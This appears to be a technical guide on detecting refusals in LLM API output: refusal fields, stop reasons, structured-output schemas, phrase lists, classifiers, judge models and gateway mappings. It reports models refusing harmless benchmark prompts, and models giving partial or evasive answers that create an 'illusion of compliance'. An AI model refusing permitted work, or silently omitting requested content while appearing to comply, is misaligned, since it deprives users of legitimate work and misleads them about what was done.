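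In the shop's loop, the same function would put the notice on the product page. The function reads the stop reason correctly but returns the description and the notice as a single string. Later code receives only that string, so it has to search the text to find out why the reply stopped.

The notice is still better than silent truncation in one respect, because its wording is fixed and a developer who discovers the problem can find every affected product with one database search. But it also hides the failure that would otherwise be easiest to detect. When reasoning has used the whole limit, the function adds the notice to an empty string, so a search for missing descriptions won't find that row.

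A safer version of the function would return the text and the stop reason separately. The shop's chat assistant could then show the notice beneath an incomplete answer, and the loop that writes product descriptions could retry the request and save only a complete description.

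## Handling the refusal field in structured outputs

Suppose the shop also adds products from suppliers' emails. For each email, its program asks a model for the product's title and price, and it uses structured output so that the reply arrives as JSON ready for the database. The schema has two fields:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "title": { "type": "string" },
    "price": { "type": "number" }
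  },
  "required": ["title", "price"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `additionalProperties` line rules out other fields, so a model that declines the request has no obvious place for an apology. The program can't read the reply if the apology breaks the schema, and it treats an apology in `title` as a product name.

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) announced Structured Outputs on August 6, 2024, along with a separate `refusal` field. If the response contains no refusal and the stop reason shows no interruption, OpenAI promises valid JSON that matches the schema.

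### How the schema restricts the reply

A model generates text one token at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability and picking one. At each step, constrained decoding excludes the tokens that would break the schema.

OpenAI first converts the schema into a grammar, which is a set of rules that defines every valid reply. In 2024 this took under 10 seconds for a typical new schema and up to a minute for a complex one, and OpenAI then kept the grammar for later requests. After each token, OpenAI's software uses the grammar to work out which tokens could come next, and lowers the probability of all the others to zero. Leaving aside spaces and line breaks, the shop's schema works roughly like this:

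| Reply so far | What can come next | Room for an apology? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | An opening brace | No |
| `{` | The field name `"title"` and a colon | No |
| `{"title":` | A quotation mark | No |
| `{"title": "` | Almost any text | Yes |
| `{"title": "Hunting knife"` | A comma, then `"price"` and a colon | No |
| `{"title": "Hunting knife", "price":` | A number | No |
| `{"title": "Hunting knife", "price": 45` | More of the number, or a closing brace | No |

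Suppose an email offers a hunting knife and the model is about to decline. Without a schema, the most likely first token might be the "I" of "I'm sorry". The grammar reduces its probability to zero, and the model has to start with a brace. An apology becomes possible only inside the title. Even then the model still has to supply a price, and it can't write "unknown", because the schema asks for a number. The result might be:

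```
{"title": "I'm sorry, I can't help with that.", "price": 0}
```

This reply matches the schema, so a JSON parser will accept it, as will a program that checks only for the right fields and types.

Willison pointed out in *OpenAI* that open-source tools such as jsonformer could already restrict models in this way if developers had access to the model itself. OpenAI brought the technique to its API because training wasn't reliable enough. On OpenAI's benchmark of complex schemas, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o matched the schema 93% of the time with training alone and 100% of the time with constrained decoding. Those figures measure only the form of the reply, so a wrong price counts as a success if it is a number.

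### How a refusal gets past the schema

OpenAI says that the model can still refuse an unsafe request, and that its reply may then not follow the schema. OpenAI must have some way to let a refusal bypass the grammar, because otherwise the model could write a refusal only inside a string, and the `refusal` field would stay empty.

OpenAI explains the grammar in some detail, but not how refusals are exempt from it. The grammar might include a separate branch for refusals, the model might produce a special token that switches the grammar off, or a separate system might write the refusal. The sample refusal in the announcement is one short sentence and used 11 output tokens, about what the model would need to write it. That is consistent with the model writing the refusal, but it doesn't show how the model could do so despite the grammar.

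It is also unclear whether the model can still switch to a refusal after it has started the JSON. If it can't, it has to write any later refusal into one of the JSON fields. A schema may make refusals less likely because it rules out the words they usually start with.

OpenAI's current guide attributes refusals to the model in one passage and to "the OpenAI safety system" in the comments of a code sample, so developers can't use the `refusal` field to tell a model-written refusal from a classifier refusal. The 2024 announcement describes the field as a string in one place and as a true-or-false value in another. The samples show a string, so a handler should check whether the field contains anything, because comparing it with `true` would miss the refusal.

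### Reading the field in OpenAI's two APIs

The refusal has a different position in each of OpenAI's text interfaces. Cut down to the essential fields, and with an invented message, the two forms look like this:

```
Chat Completions:
"message": {
  "role": "assistant",
  "refusal": "I'm sorry, I can't help with that."
},
"finish_reason": "stop"

Responses API:
"output": [
  {
    "type": "message",
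    "content": [
      {
        "type": "refusal",
        "refusal": "I'm sorry, I can't help with that."
      }
    ]
  }
]
```

The finish reason in the first form is `stop`, as it is in OpenAI's sample. A handler that checks only the finish reason would treat this refusal as a complete answer, so it also needs to check the `refusal` field. The field contains a message but no category, which makes it less useful for diagnosis than Anthropic's `stop_details`. The shop can log the message or show it to staff, but can't rely on it to identify the policy involved.

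The Responses API returns a list of output items, and a refusal appears in the content list of a message item. The output list can also contain items that aren't messages, such as a record of the model's reasoning, so code that checks only the first item may miss the refusal. OpenAI's main example goes through every item, skips those that aren't messages, and checks the type of each piece of content.

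Most Python developers describe the data they want as a Python class, and the SDK converts the class into a schema and the JSON reply into an object of that class. In Chat Completions, the object is in `message.parsed`. In the Responses API, it is in the `parsed` value of the content item, or in the shortcut `response.output_parsed`. After a refusal there is no object, so the parsed value should be `None`.

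OpenAI's shortest examples read the parsed value without checking for a refusal. If the shop did this and then tried to read the title, Python would raise an exception, because `None` has no title. That is better than publishing the refusal text, but the error message wouldn't mention a refusal, so a developer might spend time looking for a bug in the schema.

The order of the checks matters too. The sample in the 2024 announcement checks for parsed data first and treats its absence as a refusal. *Error*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes code that had worked the day before but began receiving GPT-4o replies in which both the parsed value and the refusal were `None`, although the text contained valid JSON. The 2024 sample would have treated these replies as refusals with the message "None". The current guide avoids this mistake by checking for a refusal first. A reply with neither a refusal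 nor parsed data then needs a third branch, for errors.

### Refusals in a structured stream

A program that streams a structured reply receives any refusal in separate events. OpenAI's JavaScript helper for Chat Completions signals a refusal with a `refusal.done` event. The Responses API sends the refusal text in pieces as `response.refusal.delta` events, and ordinary output as `response.output_text.delta` events.

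OpenAI's Python sample for the Responses API prints refusals and ordinary output in the same way, which is harmless when a developer is reading the screen. If the shop adapted the sample to collect the pieces in one string, the refusal would end up where the JSON should be, and the program would have discarded the event name that identified it as a refusal.

The Python sample for Chat Completions handles content and errors and then fetches the finished response, but it has no branch for refusals. A developer who starts from this sample should check `message.refusal` in that response before using the data.

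### LangChain's refusal exception

LangChain, an open-source framework for building applications with language models, raises the refusal as an exception called `OpenAIRefusalError`, which makes it as noticeable as an outage.

One of LangChain's automated tests, shown in Supermodel's *test_openai_structured_output_refusal_handling_responses_api()*, checks this for the Responses API. The test gives LangChain's parser a fake reply containing a reasoning item followed by a refusal. It passes if the parser raises `OpenAIRefusalError` and fails if the parser raises `ValueError`, Python's general exception for an unsuitable value. But it would also pass if the parser raised no exception, so it wouldn't catch a future version that ignored refusals.

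The exception also depends on settings. According to *docs*, a change to LangChain's documentation, setting `include_raw` to true returns the raw reply alongside the parsed data. LangChain then catches parsing errors and returns them under `parsing_error`. A refusal would probably end up there too, and a program that reads only `parsed` would continue with an empty value.

According to LangChain's *with_structured_output*, `json_schema` became the default method in version 0.3.0 of the OpenAI package. Earlier versions used a tool call by default to get structured data, so refusals may behave differently there, and developers using those versions should test them.

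### Valid JSON that hides a failure

The `refusal` field covers only refusals. Suppose a supplier sends the shop a holiday greeting with no product in it. The model has no safety reason to refuse, but the schema still demands a title and a price, and the reply might be:

```
{"title": "Holiday gift set", "price": 24.99}
```

OpenAI warns that the model always tries to follow the schema and may invent values if the input has nothing to do with the fields. OpenAI recommends saying in the prompt what to return in such cases, for example empty values or a particular sentence.

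That advice is hard to follow with the shop's schema because the price is a number and can't be left empty the way the title can. OpenAI also requires the schema to list every field as required, so the model can't omit the price. The developer can instead give the price the type `["number", "null"]`, which lets the model return `null` when the email contains no price. A separate status field, defined by the developer, can convey more information than `null`.

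A stricter schema can make invented values harder to notice. OpenAI lets developers set a minimum for a number, so a shop might require every price to be above zero. A model with no price to report then has to write a more plausible number than the 0 it might otherwise have written, which a simple check would catch.

An empty `refusal` field doesn't mean that OpenAI has approved the content. In the forum thread *The refusal in the API is always null*, a developer who was testing code for handling refusals asked GPT-4o mini to summarize a bomb-making article from a publication called Terrorists Weekly and list its keywords. The model returned JSON with a one-sentence summary and ten keywords, and the field was empty. Another participant objected that the model wasn't instructing anyone or producing the article. This is a reasonable defence, and the field was probably correct, because the model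 hadn't refused. But an application that relied on the field to keep such articles out would have accepted this one.

The same thread shows a refusal in a text reply without a schema, where the `refusal` field was `null`. Checking the field therefore doesn't help in the shop's original loop, which asks for plain descriptions.

### Refusals and faults that the field misses

Even with a schema, a refusal may arrive as ordinary text. *Fix* (veeceey, 2026), a proposed change to OpenAI's Python SDK, describes replies in which a content filter had intervened and the output was an apology instead of JSON. The SDK tried to parse the apology as JSON and raised a `ValidationError`, which looks like a problem with the schema. The change would instead raise an exception that names the content filter.

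The evidence for this fault is thin. When a maintainer of the SDK asked for an example that reproduced it, veeceey offered two short programs and then a simulated response, said to be based on real ones. The simulated response has the status `completed`, but in OpenAI's sample code a reply stopped by a content filter has the status `incomplete`. As of mid-February 2026, the SDK's maintainers hadn't accepted the change. Still, logging the raw text whenever validation fails takes little work, and it lets the shop's developer see at once whether the text is an apology or broken JSON.

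Faults on OpenAI's side can also cause replies that break the schema. OpenAI (2024) reported that structured outputs returned invalid responses for 86 minutes on December 19, 2024. The shop's loop would have hit parsing errors unrelated to refusals or its own code, and the right response was to try again later.

A library can also drop the field before it reaches the developer's code. One third-party library for the Go programming language had no `refusal` field until September 11, 2024, about five weeks after OpenAI's announcement, when its owner accepted *Add refusal* (qhenkart, 2024). With earlier versions, a program would have received a reply with no content and no explanation for a refusal. An application that still uses one of those versions could still have the problem.

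### Anthropic's and Google's structured outputs

Anthropic also compiles the schema into a grammar, but its API has no separate field for refusal text. It signals a refusal with the usual `refusal` stop reason. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the output may then not match the schema, because the refusal message takes precedence. The shop should therefore check the stop reason before it parses the text. A handler that parses first would report a policy decision as a JSON error.

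Like OpenAI, Anthropic doesn't explain how a refusal gets past the grammar. It describes this case as Claude refusing for safety reasons, but elsewhere attributes the `refusal` stop reason to its classifiers. It's therefore unclear what happens when Claude declines and no classifier intervenes. The grammar doesn't apply to Claude's thinking, so Claude could decide there to decline but still have to give a visible answer that fits the schema. An apology might then appear in the `title` field with an ordinary `end_turn`, and no signal would mark it as a refusal.

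A schema that works well with OpenAI's models can cause refusals on Claude. In 2024, OpenAI suggested adding a field for the model's reasoning steps, because this can improve the final answer. Anthropic warns that such a field may lead to a `reasoning_extraction` refusal.

A mismatch with the schema isn't always a refusal on Claude either. Anthropic doesn't guarantee that Claude will match the capitalisation of values from a fixed list. If the shop's schema allows the category "Garden furniture", Claude may return "Garden Furniture", and the response completes normally. A case-sensitive comparison would reject this valid answer, so Anthropic advises developers to ignore case.

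Google's *Structured outputs* doesn't mention refusals in its best practices or limitations. The Python sample passes the reply's text directly to a validator, which would raise an error if a filter had left no text. Developers still depend on Google's general safety signals to detect a blocked prompt or answer. Google documents no signal for an apology that Gemini writes inside one of the fields.

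Google's API can reject OpenAI's `refusal` field. In *OpenAI Compatibility API does not support message.refusal field set to null*, a developer describes sending a conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash through Google's interface for programs written for OpenAI. An earlier reply included `"refusal": null`, which is normal in OpenAI's format, but Google's server expected a string and returned a 400 error. If the shop's chat assistant had this problem, it could remove null `refusal` fields before sending the conversation.

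Google tells developers to validate the values and to handle output that fits the schema but has the wrong meaning. The same advice applies to OpenAI and Anthropic. For the supplier emails, the program could check that the price in the JSON appears in the email. This would catch the gift set for 24.99 and usually the apology with a price of 0.

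## Detecting refusals written as ordinary text

Even if the shop's handler checks every field described so far, it can still save an apology as a product description. *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, includes a typical case from GPT-4o mini. Cut down to the essential fields, it looks like this:

```
"message": {
  "content": "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that.",
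  "refusal": null
},
"finish_reason": "stop"
```

This request had no schema, so an empty `refusal` field was expected. But in the same thread, the field sometimes stayed null even with a schema. GPT-4o mini wrote "I'm sorry" when it had to fill a text field called `response`, and returned 0 when it had to fill an integer field.

Google documents the same behaviour for images. If a Gemini model itself declines to make an image, it usually explains in text that it can't generate unsafe images, and the finish reason is `STOP`. If a filter blocks the image, the finish reason is a code such as `IMAGE_SAFETY`. A program that requested an image can at least detect that it received text instead. The shop's loop can't use this check because its normal responses are also text.

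### Anthropic's two accounts

Anthropic has published conflicting accounts of what happens when Claude itself declines a request. Its guide to streaming refusals lists model-generated refusals as standard text responses, and Anthropic described them the same way in September 2025. But *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide with sample code that Anthropic published in June 2026, says that classifier blocks and model refusals both arrive with the stop reason `refusal`. If that were true, the shop could detect all of Claude's refusals with one line of code.

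As of late 2026, the first account is correct. Anthropic still attributes the `refusal` stop reason to its classifiers in its current reference and its guide to fallback (sending a declined request to another model).

An independent test supports the same conclusion. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent 7,664 prompts from public benchmarks to six models in August 2026, two months after the conflicting guide appeared. Jordan used stop reasons, block reasons and error codes to identify the requests that a provider's filters had stopped, and had two other models judge the remaining replies. The shares in the last column are calculated from Jordan's counts.

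| Model | Refusals reported by the API | Refusals found only in the text | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 794 | 790 | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 146 | 1,029 | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash together | 60 | 2,272 | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 1,990 | Under 0.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 1,599 | 0% |

A handler that checked only the API's signals would have missed half of Opus 5's refusals and nearly all of Haiku 4.5's. Jordan didn't test Fable 5, the model the June guide covers, but Anthropic includes it among the models whose `refusal` responses come from classifiers. Haiku 5.5, which the shop uses, also has classifiers, so its split between signaled and written refusals may differ from Haiku 4.5's.

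The benchmarks contain many prompts designed to provoke refusals, and the shop should see far fewer of them. The six models wrote refusals to between 0.4% and 2.8% of the harmless prompts from XSTest, a benchmark for exaggerated caution.

Anthropic says its API "continues to consolidate" refusal handling around the `refusal` stop reason, so the way it signals refusals may change. A handler that checks both the stop reason and the text will work either way.

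### Why a written refusal counts as a normal finish

The software that runs a model sets the stop reason according to what ended generation, such as the token limit or the special token that marks the end of the model's turn.

A model that declines a request writes two or three sentences and then produces the same end-of-turn token it would produce after a product description. The software only has to recognise that token, and it can do so without analysing what the sentences mean.

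To flag these refusals, a provider would have to add a mechanism that takes account of meaning. It could run a second model over every finished reply, but this would take extra computing time, give no result until the reply was complete, and sometimes be wrong. Or it could train the model to produce a special token whenever it declines, and have the software turn that token into a field. This would take less computing, but it would flag a refusal only if the model produced the token, which it would also have to do when it declined halfway through an answer.

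Either method would need a definition of a refusal, and the provider doesn't know what the developer plans to do with the text. For example, a company that asks for ten polite ways to turn down a refund request wants a reply full of phrases like "I'm sorry, but we can't". The developer knows what the output should look like, so they are better able to recognise a reply that doesn't fit.

### Refusals that look like answers

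*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, classed 90% of them as explicit and 10% as implicit. Refusals are harder to detect when they contain some text that is usable or looks usable. The product descriptions below are invented.

The model may do part of the work and add a note about the rest:

```
This hunting knife has a 10 cm steel blade and a walnut handle.
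Note: I have left out the section on preparing game.
```

A check of only the opening words would miss the refusal in this reply. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) handles such cases by recording whether a reply gave any of the requested content before it declined. It also grades how much of the request the whole reply provides, from none, through a substitute or a part, to all of it. The shop could keep the first sentence of the knife description, but only if a check has detected the refusal in the second.

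A complete description can also contain a disclaimer:

```
This chamomile tea has a mild, floral taste. As an AI, I can't
confirm its health benefits. Each box contains 20 bags.
```

Jordan's grading rules count a reply like this as compliance because they allow warnings and disclaimers as long as the reply contains the requested content. That makes sense for a study of how often models refuse, but a detector that follows the same rules would be too lenient for the shop, which can't publish the tea description as it stands.

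Sometimes the model does a different, easier task. If asked to describe a set of lock picks, it might write 80 good words on choosing a secure front door lock. *Refusal Steering* (2025) has a category for responses that explicitly reject the request and then offer an alternative. In one of its examples, a user wants a convincing lie to explain an absence from work, and the model offers to help with an honest explanation. If the model gives only the alternative, nothing in the text sounds like a refusal. Jordan's rules treat a different task as a refusal and a different framing of the same task as compliance, so a reader has to see the request to apply them.

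The last form is silent omission. Suppose the shop's prompt for an insecticide asks for the active ingredient and the dilution ratio:

```
This concentrate helps keep your garden free of common pests.
Always follow the instructions on the label.
```

*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) calls this partial compliance and describes it as general information that creates an "illusion of compliance" without any phrase such as "I'm sorry". The omission may not be a refusal, since models also leave things out by mistake. Either way, the program can check whether the description contains the ratio, because the shop has it in its own product data.

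People also find these cases hard to classify, and a detector can't be much more consistent than the people whose labels it is judged against. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three of the authors labelled replies independently, and the sample replies they disagreed on were cases of partial compliance.

Some unusable replies are not refusals. If the row for the oak table has no dimensions, the model may ask for them. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) labels such requests for missing information as ambiguous, because they neither refuse nor answer. A detector that looks only for refusals would let the request through to the product page, so "Is this a usable description of this product?" is a better question for the shop than "Is this a refusal?"

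### Phrase lists

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes three common ways to detect refusals in free text: searching for known phrases, using a classifier trained for the task, and asking a general-purpose model to judge.

A phrase list is the simplest detection method, because it needs only a few lines of code and no further API calls. The list in *Think Before Refusal* (2025) includes "I can't", "I don't", "I apologize" and "an AI language model". It would catch the apology at the start of this section and the disclaimer in the tea description. It would also wrongly flag a description of a mug with the slogan "I don't do Mondays".

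*sudoLLM* (2025) gives another example of a false alarm, a medical answer that begins "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort you are feeling" and goes on to give advice. The models in that study had instructions to refuse with one fixed sentence but produced many variations of it, so a developer can't make a short list of refusal phrases reliable just by prescribing the wording.

Phrase lists that centre on apologies can also miss refusals that don't contain one. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, roughly half of the models expressed little or no regret when they refused.

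Jordan's results show both kinds of error across a whole benchmark. Matching the usual opening phrases gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while the judges put it at 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. Phrase matching undercounted refusals by Opus 5, giving 7.0% against the judges' 11.5%, because Opus 5 tended to open its refusals conversationally. A list of phrases tuned on one model could therefore fail on another.

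In a smaller test, *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) compared a phrase list directly with human labels on replies to 50 harmful instructions. Its accuracy figures imply that half of the replies were refusals. The list identified 9 of these 25 refusals and wrongly flagged none of the other 25 replies. This isn't strong evidence that the list never flags non-refusals, because a list that wrongly flagged 10% of them would still have about a 7% chance of making no errors on 25 replies.

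The shop can do better than a general list because its product descriptions are so uniform. They have little reason to contain the word "I" outside a slogan or a book title. Searching for that word would therefore catch most explicit refusals in English, however the model phrased them, though it would miss the lock guide and the insecticide.

### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier is a model, usually small, that has learned from labelled examples and returns a label instead of prose. It can recognise a refusal even if the wording isn't on a list of known refusal phrases.

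*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared phrase matching with WildGuard, an open classifier, on replies to the 450 XSTest prompts. WildGuard agreed with the human consensus on 96.3% of replies, and phrase matching agreed on 90.0%. The gap was wider in *Beyond a Single Direction*, where a guard model found 21 of the 25 refusals and the phrase list found 9. But the guard model also wrongly flagged 3 of the 25 other replies as refusals.

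The best result comes from *DDOR* (2026), which tested Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a classifier small enough to run on an ordinary computer, on 400 replies labelled by three safety experts. The classifier found all 194 refusals and wrongly flagged 6 of the 206 other replies.

These tests used replies to harmful or suspicious-looking prompts. A classifier might do better on product descriptions because they all look alike, or worse because its training data included few of them. *Measuring What Matters* notes that an application may need a classifier trained on refusals from that application.

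### A second model as judge

A general-purpose model is the most flexible of the three because it can follow written instructions about what counts as a usable reply. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes a task close to the shop's, in which researchers asked models to edit texts and some models returned a refusal message instead. They found that a model judge worked better than phrase matching. They asked Llama 3.1 70B twice whether each reply was a refusal and discarded the reply if either answer was yes. Asking twice catches more refusals but also increases the chance of discarding a usable reply.

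That study gave the judge only the reply. This is enough to detect an apology, but without the request, a judge can't detect that the user asked for a description of lock picks and got a guide to door locks. Jordan's judges received both the request and the reply.

Judges tend to overcount refusals. In Jordan's comparison, the two judges' shared verdicts matched human labels on 81 of 89 replies. In 7 of the 8 disagreements, the judges labeled the reply a refusal and the person labeled it an answer. Jordan deliberately chose difficult replies, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary ones. In *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), the judge's refusal rate for text requests was 4.1 percentage points higher than the rate based on human labels.

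A small judge model can be much less accurate. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) combined a phrase search with Gemma 3 4B, one of Google's small open models. Human annotators reviewed 500 of the replies this method had labelled as refusals and found that 27.2% contained a substantive answer.

The judge can also fail to give a verdict. *Think Before Refusal* warns that a judge may refuse when assessing a suspicious-looking text. Jordan found that Gemini's safety filter sometimes returned an empty string, and dealt with this by sending the judge shorter and shorter excerpts of the reply. A judge call is an API call and can fail in all the ways described in the earlier sections, so the shop's program should treat an empty verdict as unknown. If the program only searches the verdict for the word "refusal", it will find nothing in an empty verdict and pass a reply that the judge failed to assess.

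Judging all the shop's replies would cost about 60 cents at the lowest Haiku 5.5 price if each check used 500 input tokens and 20 output tokens.

### When refusals are rare

How far the shop can trust a flag depends on both the detector's error rates and how common refusals are among the replies. In the tests in *DDOR* and *Beyond a Single Direction*, about half the replies were refusals, compared with perhaps one in eighty at the shop.

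The following numbers are illustrative. Of the shop's 10,000 replies, 9,820 have a normal stop reason, and 120 of those are refusals. The detector catches 95% of refusals and wrongly flags 1% of good replies.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 114 | 6 | 120 |
| Good descriptions | 97 | 9,603 | 9,700 |
| Total | 211 | 9,609 | 9,820 |

Only 114 of the 211 flags (54%) are correct. The detector rarely flags a good description, but there are 9,700 of them, so it wrongly flags 97. If there were a tenth as many refusals, 12 in the same 9,820 replies, only about one flag in ten would be correct. If half the replies were refusals, as in the tests, 99% of flags would be correct.

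We can apply the same calculation to the measured error rates. Doing so assumes that each detector would perform the same on product descriptions as it did in its test, which is doubtful.

| Detector | Refusals found, of 120 | False alarms, of 9,700 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative detector | 114 | 97 | 54% |
| Qwen3Guard, from *DDOR* | 120 | 283 | 30% |
| Guard model, from *Beyond a Single Direction* | 101 | 1,164 | 8% |
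| Phrase list, from *Beyond a Single Direction* | 43 | 0 | 100% |

In its own test, 97% of Qwen3Guard's flags were right, but with the same error rates only 30% would be right in the shop. The phrase list misses 77 refusals, and its zero in the last column is based on only 25 replies.

Whether 54% is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged descriptions. If an employee spends a minute on each, checking the 211 flags takes about three and a half hours, compared with 164 hours for reading all 9,820 descriptions. The shop should probably accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer refusals, since a false alarm takes a minute to check and a missed refusal goes on the website. A program that deleted every flagged description without review would delete 97 good ones.

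The shop could also run a second detector on the 211 flagged replies. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, 108 refusals and about one false alarm would remain flagged. But missed refusals would rise from 6 to 12, because the second detector would wrongly clear some that the first had found. The two detectors' mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. *The Uncontrolled Variable* cautions that even a judge from a different model family may share a blind spot with the first, and two judges could easily both accept the insecticide description.

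Spot checks won't find many of the refusals that a detector misses. If the shop's developer reads 100 of the 9,609 unflagged descriptions, the chance of seeing any of the 6 missed refusals is about 6%. Measuring the detector's catch rate on a random sample is just as difficult, since 200 replies would contain only two or three refusals. To measure it, the developer needs a separate set of known refusals, and can start with those employees confirm among the flagged replies. That set will lack the kinds of refusal that the detector never flags, so the developer should add examples of partial answers, substituted tasks and omissions by hand.

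## Keeping the signal intact through gateways, frameworks and batches

The handler described so far relies on receiving the provider's response unchanged. But many applications call models through a gateway, which passes requests to several providers, or a framework, a library with one set of functions for all of them. This software often converts responses to its own format, and the conversion can rename or drop a refusal signal.

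In the earlier example, Anthropic's API returns the stop reason `refusal` and the category `cyber` when asked to describe the penetration-testing manual. The software between the API and the shop's program determines what the program receives.

### New names for the same refusal

Inspect is a model evaluation framework made by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect changes the stop reason to `content_filter` but keeps `stop_details`, so the program can still read the category. If another model answers after the decline, Anthropic's API doesn't report the category, so Inspect can't record it.

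LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, also changes `refusal` to `content_filter`. LiteLLM's *Output* lists five possible finish reasons, all taken from OpenAI: `stop`, `length`, `tool_calls`, `function_call` and `content_filter`. If the provider's own value was different, LiteLLM keeps it in a separate field, so the refusal should arrive like this:

```
"finish_reason": "content_filter",
"provider_specific_fields": { "native_finish_reason": "refusal" }
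```

The result depends on the LiteLLM version. Anthropic introduced `refusal` in May 2025, but LiteLLM added this mapping only in 2026, in the release that *v1.83.3-stable* describes. Streaming needed a separate fix, CodSpeed's *fix(responses): map refusal stop_reason to incomplete status in streaming*, from about April 2026. Older installations may have neither change.

OpenRouter, a hosted gateway, has standardized finish reasons since January 2025, according to its *Standardized finish reasons* (2025). Its *API Reference* lists the same values as LiteLLM, except for `error` instead of `function_call`. OpenRouter also returns the provider's original value as `native_finish_reason`.

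Portkey, another gateway, began converting finish reasons to OpenAI's values by default in September 2025. Portkey's *Unified finish_reason parameter across providers* (2025) describes a header that keeps the original values. Without that header, a program that tests for `refusal` would no longer find it, because OpenAI has no finish reason with that name.

LangChain keeps the provider's original stop reason, but the field name varies by provider. It is `stop_reason` for Anthropic in *ChatAnthropic* and `finish_reason` for OpenAI in *Response metadata*. LangChain's package for Amazon Web Services uses four names for five providers. The location can vary too. In a 2025 version of LangChain's JavaScript package, the stop reason is in `additional_kwargs` for streamed replies and in `response_metadata` for ordinary ones.

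Developers do have trouble finding the stop reason. In *How to get the stop_reason in `llm.invoke`?*, a user asked for a poem and received only the sentence introducing it. The user looked for the stop reason in the printed content, but LangChain doesn't put it there.

| Intermediary | What an Anthropic refusal becomes | What the mapping loses |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | `content_filter`, with `stop_details` | The original name |
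| LiteLLM | `content_filter` | The original name, unless the program reads `native_finish_reason`; the documented format shows no category |
| OpenRouter | `content_filter`, or an error of type `refusal` | The original name, unless the program reads `native_finish_reason`; the documented format shows no category |
| Portkey | A value from OpenAI's list | The original name, unless the program sends the header |
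| LangChain | `refusal` | Nothing, but the field has a different name for other providers |

OpenRouter's documentation doesn't make clear which of the two forms an Anthropic refusal takes, so a handler should accept both.

### When the application gets the wrong reason

Renaming a signal does little harm if the handler's author knows the new name, but giving the wrong reason is worse because the handler then takes the wrong action.

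LiteLLM can also accept a request in Anthropic's format and send it to OpenAI's Responses API. LiteLLM's *v1/messages → /responses Parameter Mapping* shows how it converts the reply. The status `incomplete` becomes `max_tokens`, a function call becomes `tool_use`, and everything else becomes `end_turn`. But OpenAI also uses `incomplete` when a content filter stops a reply. The shop's handler would treat the filtered reply as truncated, raise the token limit and send the same request again.

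A refusal under structured output could disappear. LiteLLM's table covers ordinary text, reasoning and function calls, but has no row for OpenAI's `refusal` item. If LiteLLM skips the item, the shop receives an empty reply marked `end_turn`. Requests with stop sequences go through Chat Completions instead, so adding a stop sequence could change how the same refusal arrives.

Small converters can have the same problem. Code that imspsycho uploaded to Hugging Face translates OpenAI's `content_filter` to Anthropic's `end_turn`, which makes a blocked reply look like a normal finish. A converter should never turn an unfamiliar or awkward value into a success. NVIDIA's *Enum Finish Reason* is safer because it includes an `Unknown` value that carries a string, and a handler can reject anything marked `Unknown`.

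OpenRouter's *Errors and Debugging* defines an error type called `refusal` for requests that the model explicitly refuses, and assigns it the HTTP status 400. But if the error occurs during generation, the HTTP status is 200 and the 400 appears only in the response body, so a program that checks only the HTTP status would miss the refusal.

The error's standard code depends on which of OpenRouter's three formats the application uses. A refusal becomes `server_error` in the Responses format and `api_error` in Anthropic's format. Both codes look like temporary faults, so a program may well retry a request that the model will refuse again. OpenRouter adds an `error_type` field that holds the real reason in every format, and tells developers to rely on it.

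In the Responses format, OpenRouter also turns four length errors into successful replies with the finish reason `length`. One of them is `string_too_long`, which means part of the request exceeded the provider's character limit. Raising the output limit wouldn't help, because the input is too long.

### The missing finish reason in Groq's streams

A stream can also end without a stop reason. The Zaguan CoreX team makes a proxy, a program that sits between applications and providers. Its *Groq API Bug Report* (2025) describes this problem in streams from Groq, which hosts open models, and names Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B as affected. One application rejected the streams with the error "Model stream ended without a finish reason".

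The team's proxy worked around the fault by adding `stop` to any stream that ended without a finish reason. The application then accepts the reply, but the proxy cannot detect whether it was complete. If the connection closes normally halfway through a product description, the shop receives that half marked as finished. The maintainers of the Go library that the proxy used had declined to add a value for this reason.

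The evidence that Groq caused the fault is weak. Someone on Groq's forum ran the report's test command and consistently received `stop`. The reporter then ran it and also received `stop`. The reporter then said the fault appeared with several tool calls in a row, but the thread contains no example that reproduces it.

The team's logs don't settle the question either, because they record each piece of the stream after the Go library had processed it, and the library could have dropped the value. Its maintainers said they had ruled this out, but the library is an unofficial one from ZaguanLabs, so their confirmation was hardly independent. A log of the raw data from Groq during a failed session would have shown where the finish reason went missing.

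Whatever the cause, an intermediary should pass on a missing stop reason as missing. The shop can then discard the text and try again.

### The null refusal field in Google's compatibility layer

Google's 400 error for `"refusal": null`, described earlier, doesn't appear until the second turn of a conversation. *OpenAI Compatibility API does not support message.refusal field set to null* includes a test, posted later by the developer who reported the error, in which the first request succeeds and the second fails. The second request fails because it includes the first reply, which OpenAI's Java library stores with a null refusal field.

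A test with a single message would therefore pass. Google first suggested a Python method that leaves out the field, but this didn't help a developer working in Java, who had to remove it by hand. Google later said it had passed the feedback to the relevant team. The shop's product loop wouldn't have this problem, because it never sends a reply back, but its chat assistant might fail on every customer's second question.

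A second complaint about the same interface, *The finish_reason is 'stop' instead of 'tool_calls' in OpenAI-compatible endpoint*, is about replies in which the model calls a tool. A program that runs tools only after `tool_calls` would ignore such a call and treat the turn as finished. Google asked for more details, so it's unclear how common this was.

### Different conventions within Anthropic's products

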